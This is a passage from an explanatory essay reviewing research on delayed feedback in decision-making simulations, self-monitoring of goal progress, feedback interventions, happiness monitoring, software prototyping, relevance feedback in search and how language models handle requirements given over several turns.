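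He scored them by dividing the lowest possible cost by their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. They averaged 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, and between 0.44 and 0.56 when the effect was strong. The length of the delay made no measurable difference. With only nine people, this is weak evidence that delay is harmless. It also doesn't conflict with the shower example, because Diehl delayed only production's side effect on sales, while the students' changes to production reached the inventory with no added delay.

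Diehl and Sterman (1995) found in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* that people fell further short of the best possible result as delays grew longer and side effects grew stronger.

### Fighting fires at a distance

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with a simulated forest fire. The participant plays the fire chief, who sees a map and sends out crews. The fire keeps spreading while they travel. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay. *Dead time* is the time before anything starts to respond to a decision. A *time constant* is the time a decision needs to take effect, such as the crews' journey to the fire. An *information delay* is the wait for news of an effect.

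A fire chief who has given an order and sees no result cannot tell from this alone whether her crews are slow or only their reports are. If the crews are slow, she should send more of them, because the fire will be bigger when they arrive, but if only the reports are slow, the fire may already be out.

In experiments Brehmer and Allard published in 1991, participants noticed that the results of their orders came late. Most could not work out what kind of delay it was, and they used the same strategy whether or not there was a delay. A fire chief whose reports arrive late might do better to leave more decisions to the crews, who can see the fire as it is now.

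People do better with delays they can watch. *Achieving what cannot be done* reports that participants in earlier experiments had coped with the crews' travelling time, which shows on the map, by sending many crews quickly. To test whether people were judging how many crews each fire needed, Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight nearby fires that needed one crew and distant fires that needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 crews to the nearby fires and 4.2 to the distant ones, but they had also moved nearly all their crews around the forest before any fire broke out. When a second experiment, with 40 students, prevented this, performance fell and the students no longer distinguished between the two kinds of fire.

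Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students much better feedback. After each of 60 fires, the program showed them whether they had made the best choice, and if not, they had to watch the right solution play out. The students' choices did not change measurably over the 60 fires. They tended to send more crews than they needed, a habit Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry".

Overreacting like this can serve a person well in one job and ruin her in another. Sending a surplus crew to a fire is wasteful, but it puts the fire out and doesn't start a new one. In Sterman's industry, surplus orders led to surplus factories, which started the next cycle.

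### Cold stores, Tanaland and Lohhausen

In a task much like the shower, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and a colleague, Reichert, asked people to imagine that the automatic control of a cold store had broken down. They had to bring the temperature to 4°C and keep it there by setting a dial, but the temperature responded only after a delay. Participants often turned the dial too far because nothing seemed to happen, and then reversed it just as strongly. In his book *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner reports that some came to believe in rules that had nothing to do with refrigeration, such as that odd and even settings worked differently. Strohhecker's *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* cites the study among many in which people controlled a simple or complex system badly.

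Delay makes such beliefs easy to form. The temperature a person reads now results from a setting she chose some time ago, but she reads it just after choosing a new setting. If she has just tried an odd number and the temperature happens to be falling, the odd number appears to work.

Good early feedback misled participants in a simulation of Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Dörner and Franz Reither gave 12 people almost unlimited power over the region for ten simulated years and asked them to improve life for its farmers and herders. Most improved the food supply and medical care, and for some years the people of Tanaland were better off. The population then grew beyond what the land could feed, and most participants ended with a famine. The early figures were correct, but participants took them as a sign that their policy was working, when it was also leading to famine.

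Dörner and his colleagues later had people govern Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, over eight two-hour sessions. They told participants only to see that it prospered. In a lecture on this work, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983), Dörner argues that people who set goals such as making a town "more liveable" don't know exactly what they want. The most successful participants worked out what they wanted and then kept to a fairly steady course. The least successful behaved like a repair service, dealing with whatever trouble was most conspicuous and dropping it when a more conspicuous one appeared.

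Poor performers in these simulations were also more likely to react aggressively. When a factory's output fell, some threatened to execute the workers for sabotage. They had correctly seen that output was down but had invented a cause for it.

Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, criticises simulations as large as Lohhausen because nobody knows their mathematical properties. Diehl could change one property of his factory at a time to find out what caused the failures, but researchers cannot do this with such large simulations. Dörner illustrates his findings by comparing the very best participants with the very worst, which makes the differences look larger than they would across the whole group. Some of these differences may be results of doing badly rather than causes of it. Buchner reports that a questionnaire about people's sense of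 control correlated much more strongly with performance when they answered it after a simulation than before.

A smaller experiment that Buchner describes gives cleaner evidence that people misread feedback. Jens Beckmann had participants control a system with three inputs and three outputs. Some were shown a machine with dials and gauges. Others were shown a cherry tree, governed by the same equations, that needed water, light and warmth and produced cherries, leaves and insects. Those given the machine learned how it worked, but those given the tree learned nothing about it, presumably because they held on to what they already believed about trees.

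### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologist Robin Hogarth argued that whether people can trust what experience has taught them depends on the feedback they received. He called a learning environment *kind* when feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate, and *wicked* when it is missing, late or distorted. In a wicked environment, people can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

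His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues with his fingers and predicted the disease, and a week or two later they fell ill. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them. Every case seemed to confirm his skill, and more cases would only have made him more confident. Like Sterman's participants, he treated something he had caused as if it were independent of his actions.

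Sterman gives drinking as an example of successful learning. Inexperienced drinkers often overshoot because they take another drink before the last one has had its effect. Most learn to allow for the alcohol already on its way, since each lesson takes only an evening and the hangover makes it memorable. People can't learn about investment this way, because the average cycle in Sterman's experiment lasted 46 simulated years, longer than most careers. A real firm also cannot see how much its competitors have ordered. Wiener's bottle manufacturer learned from his mistake, but by then he was bankrupt and had no factory where he could apply the lesson.

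In a 2015 article with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, Hogarth distinguished between the setting where a person learns and the setting where she uses what she has learned. A learning environment is kind if the two match. A manager may get fast, accurate feedback for years while her orders are too small to move the market. That feedback is good training for running a small firm, but it will mislead her when she takes over a large one.

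The account explains the physician and the investor better than it explains Brehmer and Elg's students. The students got prompt, accurate feedback on 60 similar fires and still did not learn how many crews to send. They were told when an answer was wrong and even saw the right one, but that did not show them how to work out the answer for the next fire.

### Practice, decision aids and training

All these participants looked at the feedback and tried to act on it, which people do not always do. But most of them were new to the simulation and spent a few hours on it, and people who do a job every day may do much better. They can also change the job to make it easier. For example, many American cities place their fire stations so that a crew can reach any house within a set number of minutes, so the fire chief doesn't have to make some hard predictions. Experiments that don't allow such changes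 probably make people seem worse at coping with delay than they are outside the laboratory.

How well people control a system also depends on what they think is at stake. Buchner describes a study in which people fought an epidemic in a simulated town. Those who believed the disease was smallpox took more time and controlled it better than those who believed it was influenza, although the simulation was the same. Some laboratory failures may therefore happen because people don't care enough about the outcome.

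Expertise has been of limited help. Even the best of Sterman's 49 participants, who included executives with experience of investment decisions, scored four times the optimum, where lower was better. In an American study, 150 people ran a simulated chocolate company. Business owners did better than business students, who did better than psychology students, but all three groups lost money.

Practice can improve results without improving understanding. Diehl's students got better over their 13 trials. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) studied people who managed a new product several times. They found that experience raised average performance but did not reduce the damage from more complex feedback. According to Strohhecker, a naive fixed policy beat the participants in 87% of cases. People can also learn to control a system they cannot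 explain. Buchner describes an experiment by Donald Broadbent in which participants ran a simple city transport system satisfactorily but could not answer questions about how it worked. This kind of skill may fail when the system changes.

One suggested remedy is to teach people how quantities accumulate. Strohhecker gave 79 German business students a test with questions such as when a bank held the most customers, given how many entered and left each minute. They averaged 49%. The students also managed the stock of a product that took three weeks to make. Those who understood accumulation better managed the stock moderately better, but the relationship almost disappeared once Strohhecker allowed for intelligence and knowledge of economics. Teaching accumulation alone may therefore not help much.

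The review *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* found that decision aids have a mixed record. Displaying the same information differently does not seem to be enough. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants' explanations showed that they knew what made the task complex, but they could not handle that complexity with either of two feedback formats. Explaining how the task works looks more promising. In an experiment reported in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people managed simulated software projects. Those who received *cognitive feedback*, which explains how the parts of a task affect one another, performed best, followed by those who received *feedforward*, or guidance before they acted. Earlier studies had found that showing people only the results of their decisions did not improve performance.

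Another approach is to have people stop and examine their own decisions, as Dörner's more successful participants did unprompted. In a 2009 study by Dominik Güss and colleagues, people fighting a simulated fire paused to write answers to questions about what they understood, what they did not and what they would do differently. They did better than people who were given no questions and people who spent the break on an unrelated task.

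In *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, Donovan, Güss and Naslund (2015) tried this with 69 graduate business students, most of whom had worked above entry level. Each student ran the simulated chocolate company for at least eight simulated months, starting with about $2.18 million. Beforehand, 38 of them had ten minutes of training in the steps of a decision, from setting a goal to checking the effects. These students also kept a sheet of questions about what they had done well and what they could do better. Over the eight months, the trained students' balance averaged $1.66 million and the others' $1.22 million, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

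This is a large effect for ten minutes of training, but it could have other explanations. The two groups were different sections of the same course, and Donovan and colleagues did not assign students to them at random. They also tested only the company that the students ran straight after the training, so the study does not show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to other work.

The trained students changed their advertising about twice as often as the others and came closer to meeting the unmet demand for nut chocolate. But among students whose balance had fallen below $2 million by the second month, the trained ones did not respond with significantly more changes than the others. Both groups lost money on average, and only 11% of all students finished with more than $2 million.

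## What monitoring progress does to people's results

Participants in the experiments on delay could see the state of the fire or the factory on a screen, but someone who wants to lose weight or save money has to check their own progress. Psychologists have run many trials in which they persuade people to check more often, to test whether this brings them closer to their goals. On average it does, by a modest amount, but the effect depends a lot on what they check.

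Most of this work starts from the *control theory of self-regulation*, which Charles Carver and Michael Scheier set out in 1982. It applies the feedback loop that Wiener and his colleagues described to personal goals. A woman might set herself a standard, such as losing two pounds a week. Now and then she compares her actual loss with that standard and, if she has fallen short, eats less or exercises more. Monitoring is central to the theory because she can't correct a shortfall she hasn't noticed. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, cite evidence that strong intentions are not enough. In 47 earlier experiments, a medium-to-large change in what people intended produced only a small-to-medium change in what they did.

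An experiment by Janet Polivy and her colleagues shows how little it can take to make a gap visible. They asked female dieters to eat as many chocolates as they needed to judge the taste. Some women left their wrappers on the table, and others dropped them into a wastebasket already half full of wrappers. The women with wrappers in front of them ate fewer, presumably because they could see how many they had eaten.

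### How much monitoring helps

Harkin and colleagues selected 138 studies, covering 19,951 people, from more than 22,000 records. Each study randomly assigned adults to a programme that encouraged monitoring or to a comparison group, and measured both how often they monitored and how well they did. The programmes had people count their steps, weigh themselves, keep food diaries or take their own blood pressure. On average, people in the programmes did 0.40 standard deviations better than the comparison groups. This means the average person in a programme did better than about 66 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the programmes had made no difference.

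The true figure may be lower, because small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. In a complete set of studies, the small ones should scatter evenly above and below the average, but here too few fell below it. A technique called *trim and fill* estimates how many studies are missing and adds imaginary ones to restore the balance. It added 31, which reduced the effect to 0.19 (58 per cent instead of 66).

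Harkin and colleagues think this adjustment is too severe. Trim and fill can underestimate an effect when the studies differ greatly from one another, as these did, and none are missing. As evidence that few were missing, Harkin and colleagues point to nine unpublished studies they found, which averaged 0.42, almost the same as the published ones. But those nine are weak evidence about the studies their search didn't find. A better argument against the adjustment is that the 70 studies with at least 35 people in each group averaged 0.33, since researchers are less likely to abandon a large study when its results disappoint them. The effect is probably real but smaller than 0.40.

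Some of the effect may come from the presence of other people rather than from the information. When participants monitored in public, for example by weighing themselves at a class, the average effect was 0.55. It was 0.47 when they took their readings alone but reported them to someone, and 0.19 when they kept the readings to themselves. The scales show the same number at home as in front of a class, so a theory about detecting gaps doesn't explain why the class should help. Harkin and colleagues suggest that people monitored in public may feel accountable or publicly committed, or may want to please the researchers. The effect was also larger when people wrote their readings down (0.43 against 0.29), perhaps because a written figure is harder to ignore. However, these comparisons are between different studies, and the public programmes may have differed from the private ones in other ways.

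All but one of the 138 studies were about health, and the exception was about how people spent their time. Among the health studies, effects varied from about 0.6 for blood pressure, asthma and physical activity to 0.30 for weight and 0.23 for diet.

### Monitoring a behaviour or its result

A person who wants to lose weight can monitor her behaviour, by recording her snacks, or the outcome, by weighing herself. Harkin and colleagues predicted a *matching effect*, in which people mainly change whichever of the two they monitor. The average effects fit the prediction.

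| What people monitored | Effect on behaviour | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.79 (17 studies) | 0.14 (8 studies) |
| Outcomes | 0.17 (4 studies) | 0.62 (30 studies) |

The effects of 0.14 and 0.17 were too small, or too uncertain, to distinguish from zero.

An "outcome" here means how far a person has got toward her goal at any point, not just at the end. A dieter who weighs herself every Monday sees her outcome many times along the way, so she is much better off than the passenger in the windowless van. While a person can still change course, she can check what she is doing or how far it has got her, and the table compares the two.

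Harkin and colleagues explain the matching effect by pointing out that people can usually reach a goal in several ways. A household that wants a lower energy bill could take shorter showers, change its light bulbs or fit solar panels. Someone who times her showers notices when one runs too long and takes a shorter one next time, but she learns nothing about the heating, which may cost far more. Someone who checks the meter reading every week has a reason to try anything that might lower it, so the bill is likely to fall, though her showers may not get any shorter.

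An intermediate goal is a behaviour that people monitor for the sake of something else. The matching effect suggests that people are likely to achieve an intermediate goal they monitor closely, whether or not it helps them reach their final goal. Monitoring a behaviour therefore makes most sense when its effect on the final goal is strong and well established, as with taking a prescribed tablet. If many behaviours affect the final goal, or nobody is sure which ones do, people should monitor something closer to that goal. When the behaviour is itself the final goal, they should monitor the behaviour. Someone who wants to get into the habit of exercising should count sessions rather than track weight, because he could lose weight by skipping lunch.

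Watching the outcome has drawbacks too. Weight responds slowly to a change in diet and varies from day to day, so someone who relies on the scales alone can make the errors that delay causes. She also can't tell from the scales which habit to change. One compromise is to record the behaviour every day and check the outcome less often, to confirm that the behaviour is having the effect she expects. The four averages in the table don't test this plan.

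Something researchers call an outcome may be only a step toward what people want. In a trial that Harkin and colleagues describe, patients with heart failure learned to weigh themselves daily and reported doing so. Presumably few of them cared about their weight for its own sake, and twelve months later their quality of life was no better than that of patients who had received usual care.

### How far to trust the matching effect

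The off-diagonal effects in the table rest on few studies. Eight measured how monitoring behaviour affects outcomes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their average effect runs from −0.18 to 0.46, wide enough to include the overall average of 0.40. Only four measured how monitoring outcomes affects behaviour. The studies also covered different goals. Blood pressure and blood glucose monitors, which measure outcomes, had some of the largest effects of any device, but this may have more to do with the illnesses they are used for than with monitoring outcomes in general.

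A small effect on outcomes is also roughly what we would expect if monitoring changes a behaviour but that behaviour has little effect on the outcome. Suppose, using an invented figure, that improving someone's snacking by one standard deviation changes her weight by a fifth of a standard deviation. A programme that improves snacking by 0.79 would then change weight by about 0.16, close to the 0.14 in the table. On this reading, the effect of monitoring weakens with each step between what a person monitors and the outcome she wants, and matching has no special effect of its own. In the six studies where Harkin and colleagues could trace both changes together, the change in behaviour accounted for part of the change in outcomes.

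A newer meta-analysis favours this simpler reading. Tarricone, Petracca and colleagues (2024), in *Which behaviour change techniques work best for diabetes self-management mobile apps?*, reviewed 57 randomised trials of phone apps for people with diabetes. Their outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Across the 54 trials with usable figures, people with an app ended with an HbA1c 0.36 percentage points lower than people without one. Apps that had people monitor their behaviour lowered HbA1c by 0.46 points, while apps without that feature lowered it by 0.15. If the matching effect held strictly, the apps that monitored behaviour should have done little for this outcome.

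Apps that had people monitor outcomes also did better than those that did not (0.45 points against 0.20). But many apps had people monitor both outcomes and behaviour, and when Tarricone and colleagues considered several features together, only monitoring behaviour and helping people take their medication were still clearly associated with better results. This makes sense for diabetes, where taking medication and choosing what to eat directly affect blood sugar. However, the finding is fragile, because no feature stood out in the combined analysis once the researchers left out eight small pilot trials. The apps also differed in many ways, since nobody had assigned the features at random.

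The benefit of the apps seemed to grow for about nine months and then decline, although only five trials reported results at nine months and only nine trials did at twelve months. Tarricone and colleagues lacked data on how much people used the apps, so they couldn't tell whether monitoring had become less effective or people were doing less of it. They cite a review in which 43 per cent of people dropped out of app programmes for chronic diseases.

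### Feedback that makes people do worse

In a trial by Carli and colleagues, which Harkin and colleagues also describe, people who monitored their sun exposure with an ultraviolet meter spent more time in the sun, protected themselves less and got more sunburn than people without one. Perhaps they treated a reading below the danger level as permission to stay in the sun. This is compatible with control theory, because someone whose exposure is below the limit has no gap to correct.

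Harm seems to be common when feedback comes from somebody else, as it often does at work or school. In *Feedback Interventions*, the psychologists Kluger and DeNisi dispute the belief that telling people how they are doing almost always improves their performance. Their earlier meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), covered 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons.

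Chance would produce some of those bad results. The meta-analysis drew on 23,663 observations, or about 39 per comparison. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41 and every comparison had 39 observations, about one in ten comparisons would show a negative effect by chance. More than one in three did, so feedback must have done harm in some settings, unless the groups also differed in some other way.

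Whether feedback was positive or negative made no difference, on average, to its effect. Kluger and DeNisi think the effect depends on where feedback directs a person's attention. A pupil who hears that her third paragraph doesn't follow from her second will probably think about the paragraphs. If she hears that she is a gifted writer, or a hopeless one, she will probably think about herself, which leaves less attention for the essay and may stir up feelings that interfere with her work. In their data, feedback containing either praise or destructive criticism tended to have weaker effects than feedback containing neither.

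They also found that feedback helped more when a task was simple or familiar. Beginners at something difficult, who probably need feedback most, therefore gained least from it. This may explain why public monitoring worked so well in Harkin and colleagues' studies, even though it must have made people think about themselves. Walking more and taking tablets on time are simple tasks, whereas a surgeon learning a new operation might do worse with an audience.

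Kluger and DeNisi advise giving feedback only together with goals that people have already set, because it is then more likely to direct their attention to the task. Harkin and colleagues similarly found larger effects when a programme combined monitoring with goal setting or planning. But the theory about attention came after most of the data it explains, and Kluger and DeNisi admit they cannot explain why feedback on tennis works differently from feedback on managing employees. According to *A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024), research on feedback at work is still not "a story of coherent and cumulative progress".

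### Choosing not to look

Trials of monitoring begin by getting people to monitor their progress, which many don't do on their own. *'The Ostrich Problem'* (Webb, Chang and Benn, 2013) collects cases in which people deliberately avoid or reject information about their progress. Some people with diabetes avoid testing their blood glucose, and few people keep track of their household energy use, their bank balance or what they eat.

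Chang, Webb and Benn (2017), in *Why Do People Act Like the Proverbial Ostrich?*, asked people why they were not monitoring their personal goals. Some of the reasons people endorsed most strongly were that they were making poor progress and that information about their progress would force them to change their beliefs or do something they didn't want to do. They also said that thinking about the goal upset them.

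If what people say here is true, they are least likely to check their progress when they have the most to correct. A man who weighs himself only in good weeks gets accurate readings but a false picture of his year, because the bad weeks are missing. Friends who notice the gaps can judge his progress better than he does.

The ostrich problem may also explain why the programmes in Harkin and colleagues' meta-analysis increased the frequency of monitoring so much, by 1.98 standard deviations, since people who rarely check their progress have plenty of room to check it more. But that figure partly depends on Harkin and colleagues' assumption that comparison groups did no monitoring unless prompted, which researchers rarely checked. In studies where the comparison group did some monitoring, the difference was 0.68.

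Not checking progress is sometimes reasonable. Zhang and Esposito proved that a check has no value if it can't change what a company does, and the same applies to people. Someone whose pension is locked away for twenty years gains little by reading its value every morning. But the people Chang and colleagues questioned could have acted on the information, and they avoided it partly because they would have felt obliged to do so.

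### Seeing bad results and investing more

Other people look, see that things are going badly and do more of what has failed. Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, called this *escalation of commitment*. In an experiment he published in 1976, business students played an executive at a company in decline. Some chose which of its two divisions should get an extra $10 million for research. They then saw how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

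Students whose chosen division had got worse gave it about $13 million of the new money on average, while those whose division had improved gave it about $9 million. Staw gave the same bad results to other students but told them that an earlier executive had made the first choice. They also gave the division about $9 million, so the extra $4 million or so came from having made the choice oneself, not from any greater need a failing division might have. Staw attributed it to a wish to show that the choice had been right.

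The students compared the results with what they had hoped for, found a gap and increased their effort. This fits control theory, which predicts that people adjust when they find a gap but doesn't specify whether they should do more of the same, try another method or drop the goal. The division's figures couldn't settle that choice either, so the students' wish to justify themselves could influence it. Because the students were spending imaginary money, the experiment shows that responsibility can have this effect, but not how much real companies lose by it.

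Deciding in advance what will count as failure may help. Itamar Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that people put less money into a losing course if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change policy. They also put in less if they expected others to judge them on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out. Harkin and colleagues cite a study by Chambers and Swanson in which people who had kept their weight down also tended to have a clear limit, such as a gain of ten pounds or one dress size, at which they took action.

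### Goals that watching may damage

A man who can't sleep looks at the clock and tries harder to fall asleep. He too has compared his state with his goal and tried to close the gap, but trying keeps him awake, so looking at the clock more often would make his night worse.

In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster calls such cases *states that are essentially by-products*, meaning states that can come about only as a side effect of actions people take for some other reason. His examples include sleep, behaving naturally, forgetting something painful and impressing others by one's indifference to their opinion.

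1. Some states require a person not to be attending to them or working at them.
2. To pursue a state directly, she must keep it in mind and work at it.
3. So by pursuing one of these states directly, she prevents it.

Elster allows that a person can sometimes reach a goal like this indirectly. The man in bed can take a sleeping pill or read a dull book. He is in effect delegating the task of getting to sleep, and this works best if he stops checking on it, whereas in every other case so far, a person who delegates her goal gives up something valuable when she can no longer see the process.

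The argument is stronger for some of these states than for others. Planning a spontaneous remark is a contradiction, because a planned remark is not spontaneous. Trying to sleep is not a contradiction. It tends to keep people awake, but some people who try succeed. John Stuart Mill made a similar claim about happiness in his *Autobiography*: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." A person could conceivably ask and answer yes, so experiments are needed to test whether Mill was right.

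### Watching one's own happiness

Trying to be happy might make a person less happy, and so might checking whether she is. Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein tested these separately and together in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*. Everyone listened to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which the researchers chose because it is discordant and listeners may not be sure whether they are enjoying it. One group simply listened, a second tried to feel as happy as possible, a third continually moved a slider to show how happy they felt, and a fourth combined the second and third groups' tasks.

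Participants rated their happiness and mood before and after the music, and adjusted a drawn face on a range from frown to smile. Those who used the slider got less of a lift from the music than those who did not, according to both the happiness ratings and the faces. Trying to be happy mainly lowered mood ratings.

Schooler and colleagues call these results preliminary and offer a rival explanation. The people who simply listened may have been no happier than the others. When asked afterwards, they may have reasoned that they must feel good because they had just been listening to music, while those who had used the slider had a more accurate sense of how they felt. Using a slider throughout the piece may also be distracting, whatever it measures. A group who used one to rate the music's loudness would have helped to test that possibility.

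Some related experiments avoid the first difficulty by waiting before measuring the result. Timothy Wilson, Schooler and others had people choose a poster to take home. Two weeks later, those who had first analysed why they liked or disliked each poster were less satisfied with their choice than those who had chosen without analysing, and less likely to have hung it up. By then nobody was asking them for reasons, so the analysis seems to have led them to pick posters they liked less. In another study, people who had analysed their romantic relationship became worse at predicting how they would rate it later, but not if they had to give their rating within three seconds. Perhaps briefly noticing a feeling does less harm than analysing it.

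Schooler and colleagues also asked 475 people, many of them friends and colleagues, to predict how much they would enjoy New Year's Eve 1999 and to report in the following two months how much they had. About 83 per cent had enjoyed it less than they expected. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell short of predictions by an average of 2.43 points among people who had planned a big party, 1.57 among those who had planned a small one, and 0.9 among those with no plans to celebrate.

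A larger shortfall means more disappointment, not necessarily less enjoyment, so it isn't enough to show that people who pursue enjoyment lose it. Among people who planned to spend equal time and money, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with a shortfall 0.82 points larger, which means actual enjoyment was 0.18 points higher. The result for preparation time is harder to dismiss. Among people with the same expectations and budget, those who planned to spend longer preparing tended to enjoy the night less. They may have been trying too hard to have fun, or they may have been hosts, who had to cook and clear up.

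A test in everyday life gave a less worrying result. Tamlin Conner and Katie Reid had people report their happiness by text message for two weeks, some much more often than others. Reporting more often had no overall effect on their happiness, but it seemed to make people with few symptoms of depression somewhat happier and people with more symptoms less happy. If both findings are right, Mill's rule fails for people in general but may hold for those who are likely to dislike the answer. Answering a text message also takes only a few seconds, whereas the listeners in Schooler and colleagues' experiment monitored their happiness continuously.

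Later research by Iris Mauss and colleagues found that people who valued happiness highly tended to have lower well-being. In an experiment summarised in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, they led some people to value happiness more before watching a cheerful film clip, and those people enjoyed it less. Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the pattern. In a study of Spanish women, *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, valuing happiness went with more negative feelings but had no significant overall association with the other two measures of well-being. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes research in which the association was reversed among students in Japan and Taiwan, possibly because they were more inclined to seek happiness in the company of others.

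The questionnaires in the earlier studies may have mixed two attitudes together. Neuroscience News' *Overthinking Happiness Can Lower Life Satisfaction* describes how Felicia Zerwas and colleagues separated *aspiring* to happiness, which means seeing it as a very important goal, from *concern* about happiness, which involves judging how happy one is. Across samples totalling 1,815 people, those who were more concerned about their happiness had lower well-being, both at the time and later, but those who aspired to it more did not. In a diary study, concerned people also felt worse about their own feelings during pleasant events, which accounted for part of the link between concern and lower well-being. For example, a woman at her own birthday party might notice that she is only fairly happy and be disappointed in herself for it.

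This is a problem for Elster's argument if happiness is one of his by-products, because people who made it a goal came to no harm. Harm seems to come instead from comparing one's happiness with a standard, the step recommended in control theory. But the three studies used surveys, diaries and following people over time, according to the abstract printed by Neuroscience News, and were not experiments, as the site calls them. Becoming depressed may make people worry about how happy they are, rather than the reverse, and following them over time only partly rules this out.

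Someone who wants to be happier could monitor what she does rather than how she feels. She might record how often she sees her friends or goes to the choir, without assessing how much she is enjoying herself at the time. The research on monitoring suggests that she would then see her friends more often. Whether this would make her happier depends on whether she has picked the right activities, which people often predict badly, so she would still need to consider occasionally how she has been feeling. Once a month is probably often enough, at a time when she isn't in the middle of one of the activities.

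## Checking delegated work before it is finished

A person who delegates work can ask to see it before it is finished. A tenant who wants warm grey walls can have the decorator paint one square metre first, and may find that it looks purple by lamplight. She only has to notice the problem, not foresee it, and the decorator has lost fifteen minutes instead of three days. Samples, drafts and questions restore some of the process feedback that people give up when they delegate, but they take time to review or answer.

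### Prototypes and specifications

People who order software can write down everything it should do before anyone builds it, or the programmers can quickly build a rough version, called a prototype, and change it after people try it. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared the two methods at UCLA. Seven teams built the same small program for estimating the cost of a software project. Four began with a written specification and three with a prototype.

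The prototyping teams wrote programs that performed about as well as the specifying teams' programs, with about 40 per cent less code and 45 per cent less effort. Their programs were easier to learn and use but scored somewhat lower on functionality and robustness. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

People trying out a prototype can notice that it is awkward to use, which is hard to describe in advance. But they seldom type a date in the wrong format, so they are unlikely to find out what happens when someone does. Someone writing a specification can work through such cases deliberately. This may explain the pattern of results, though the prototyping teams may also have saved some effort by building less.

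Seven teams is a small sample. Even if all three prototyping teams had worked less than all four specifying teams, chance alone would produce that split once in 35 experiments, since there are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven. Researchers have run few comparisons of this kind because each observation requires a whole software project. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) report that most later writers recommended mixing the two methods, but few explained how.

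### Repairing a search by marking results

Someone searching for documents can correct her request without stating the missing condition. In *relevance feedback*, she marks some of the first results as relevant or irrelevant, and the search program changes her query to match. Taylor's librarians did much the same by hand when they showed a reader the results of a brief search.

J. J. Rocchio worked out the classic formula in the 1960s. The program represents each query and each document as a list of numbers, one for each term, and computes a new query *q*′ from the old query *q*:

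*q*′ = *α* × *q* + *β* × (average of the relevant documents) − *γ* × (average of the irrelevant documents)

Suppose a woman types "jaguar" and wants the animal. With the terms in the order (jaguar, car, animal), her query is (1, 0, 0). She marks one document, (1, 0, 1), as relevant and another, (1, 1, 0), as irrelevant. With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.15, the new query is

(1, 0, 0) + 0.75 × (1, 0, 1) − 0.15 × (1, 1, 0) = (1.6, −0.15, 0.75)

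Programs usually set negative numbers to zero, which gives (1.6, 0, 0.75).

A simple way to score a document is to multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the query and add up the results. Both documents scored 1 under the old query. Under the new one, the document about the animal scores 2.35 and the one about the car scores 1.6. A document that mentions animals but not jaguars rises from 0 to 0.75. It might be a relevant article that uses only the Latin name, *Panthera onca*, or an irrelevant one about hamsters.

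The program gives irrelevant documents less weight because they can be irrelevant for many different reasons, while relevant ones tend to resemble one another. Rejecting a document is therefore a weak signal. If the woman had marked only the car document, her query would have become (0.85, 0, 0), which ranks every document as before, so she needs to mark at least one relevant document too. But that document's incidental features also enter the query. If it is about a zoo in Brazil, later results may drift toward zoos and Brazil.

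### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People can correct a chatbot in ordinary language, so they might start with a vague request and add conditions as they think of them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well language models handle this. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and cut each one into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. The tested model received either the whole problem at once or at most one piece per turn from a second model playing the user.

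Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions came one piece at a time. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries for 93 per cent of the complete instructions but 46 per cent of the divided ones. Models that received all the pieces in a single list did about 95 per cent as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces accounted for little of the drop.

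The models also became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on it. A model that has heard only about 20 snowballs an hour and a target of 60 may answer "three hours", and must give up that answer when it learns about the melting. (The right answer is five.)

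Comparing a request made in stages with a complete one is fair only if the person could have written the complete one. Someone who has not yet thought about melting can only add that condition later, and if she never does, the answer will be wrong. But once she knows all her conditions, she should probably start a new conversation. When the simulated user restated everything at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59 to 77. When GPT-4o received the same list in a new conversation, it scored 91. The 14-point difference seems to come from having its own earlier attempts in view.

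The simulated users only supplied facts. They never objected to a mistake, as a real person looking at a draft might, but they also never changed their minds or forgot to mention something.

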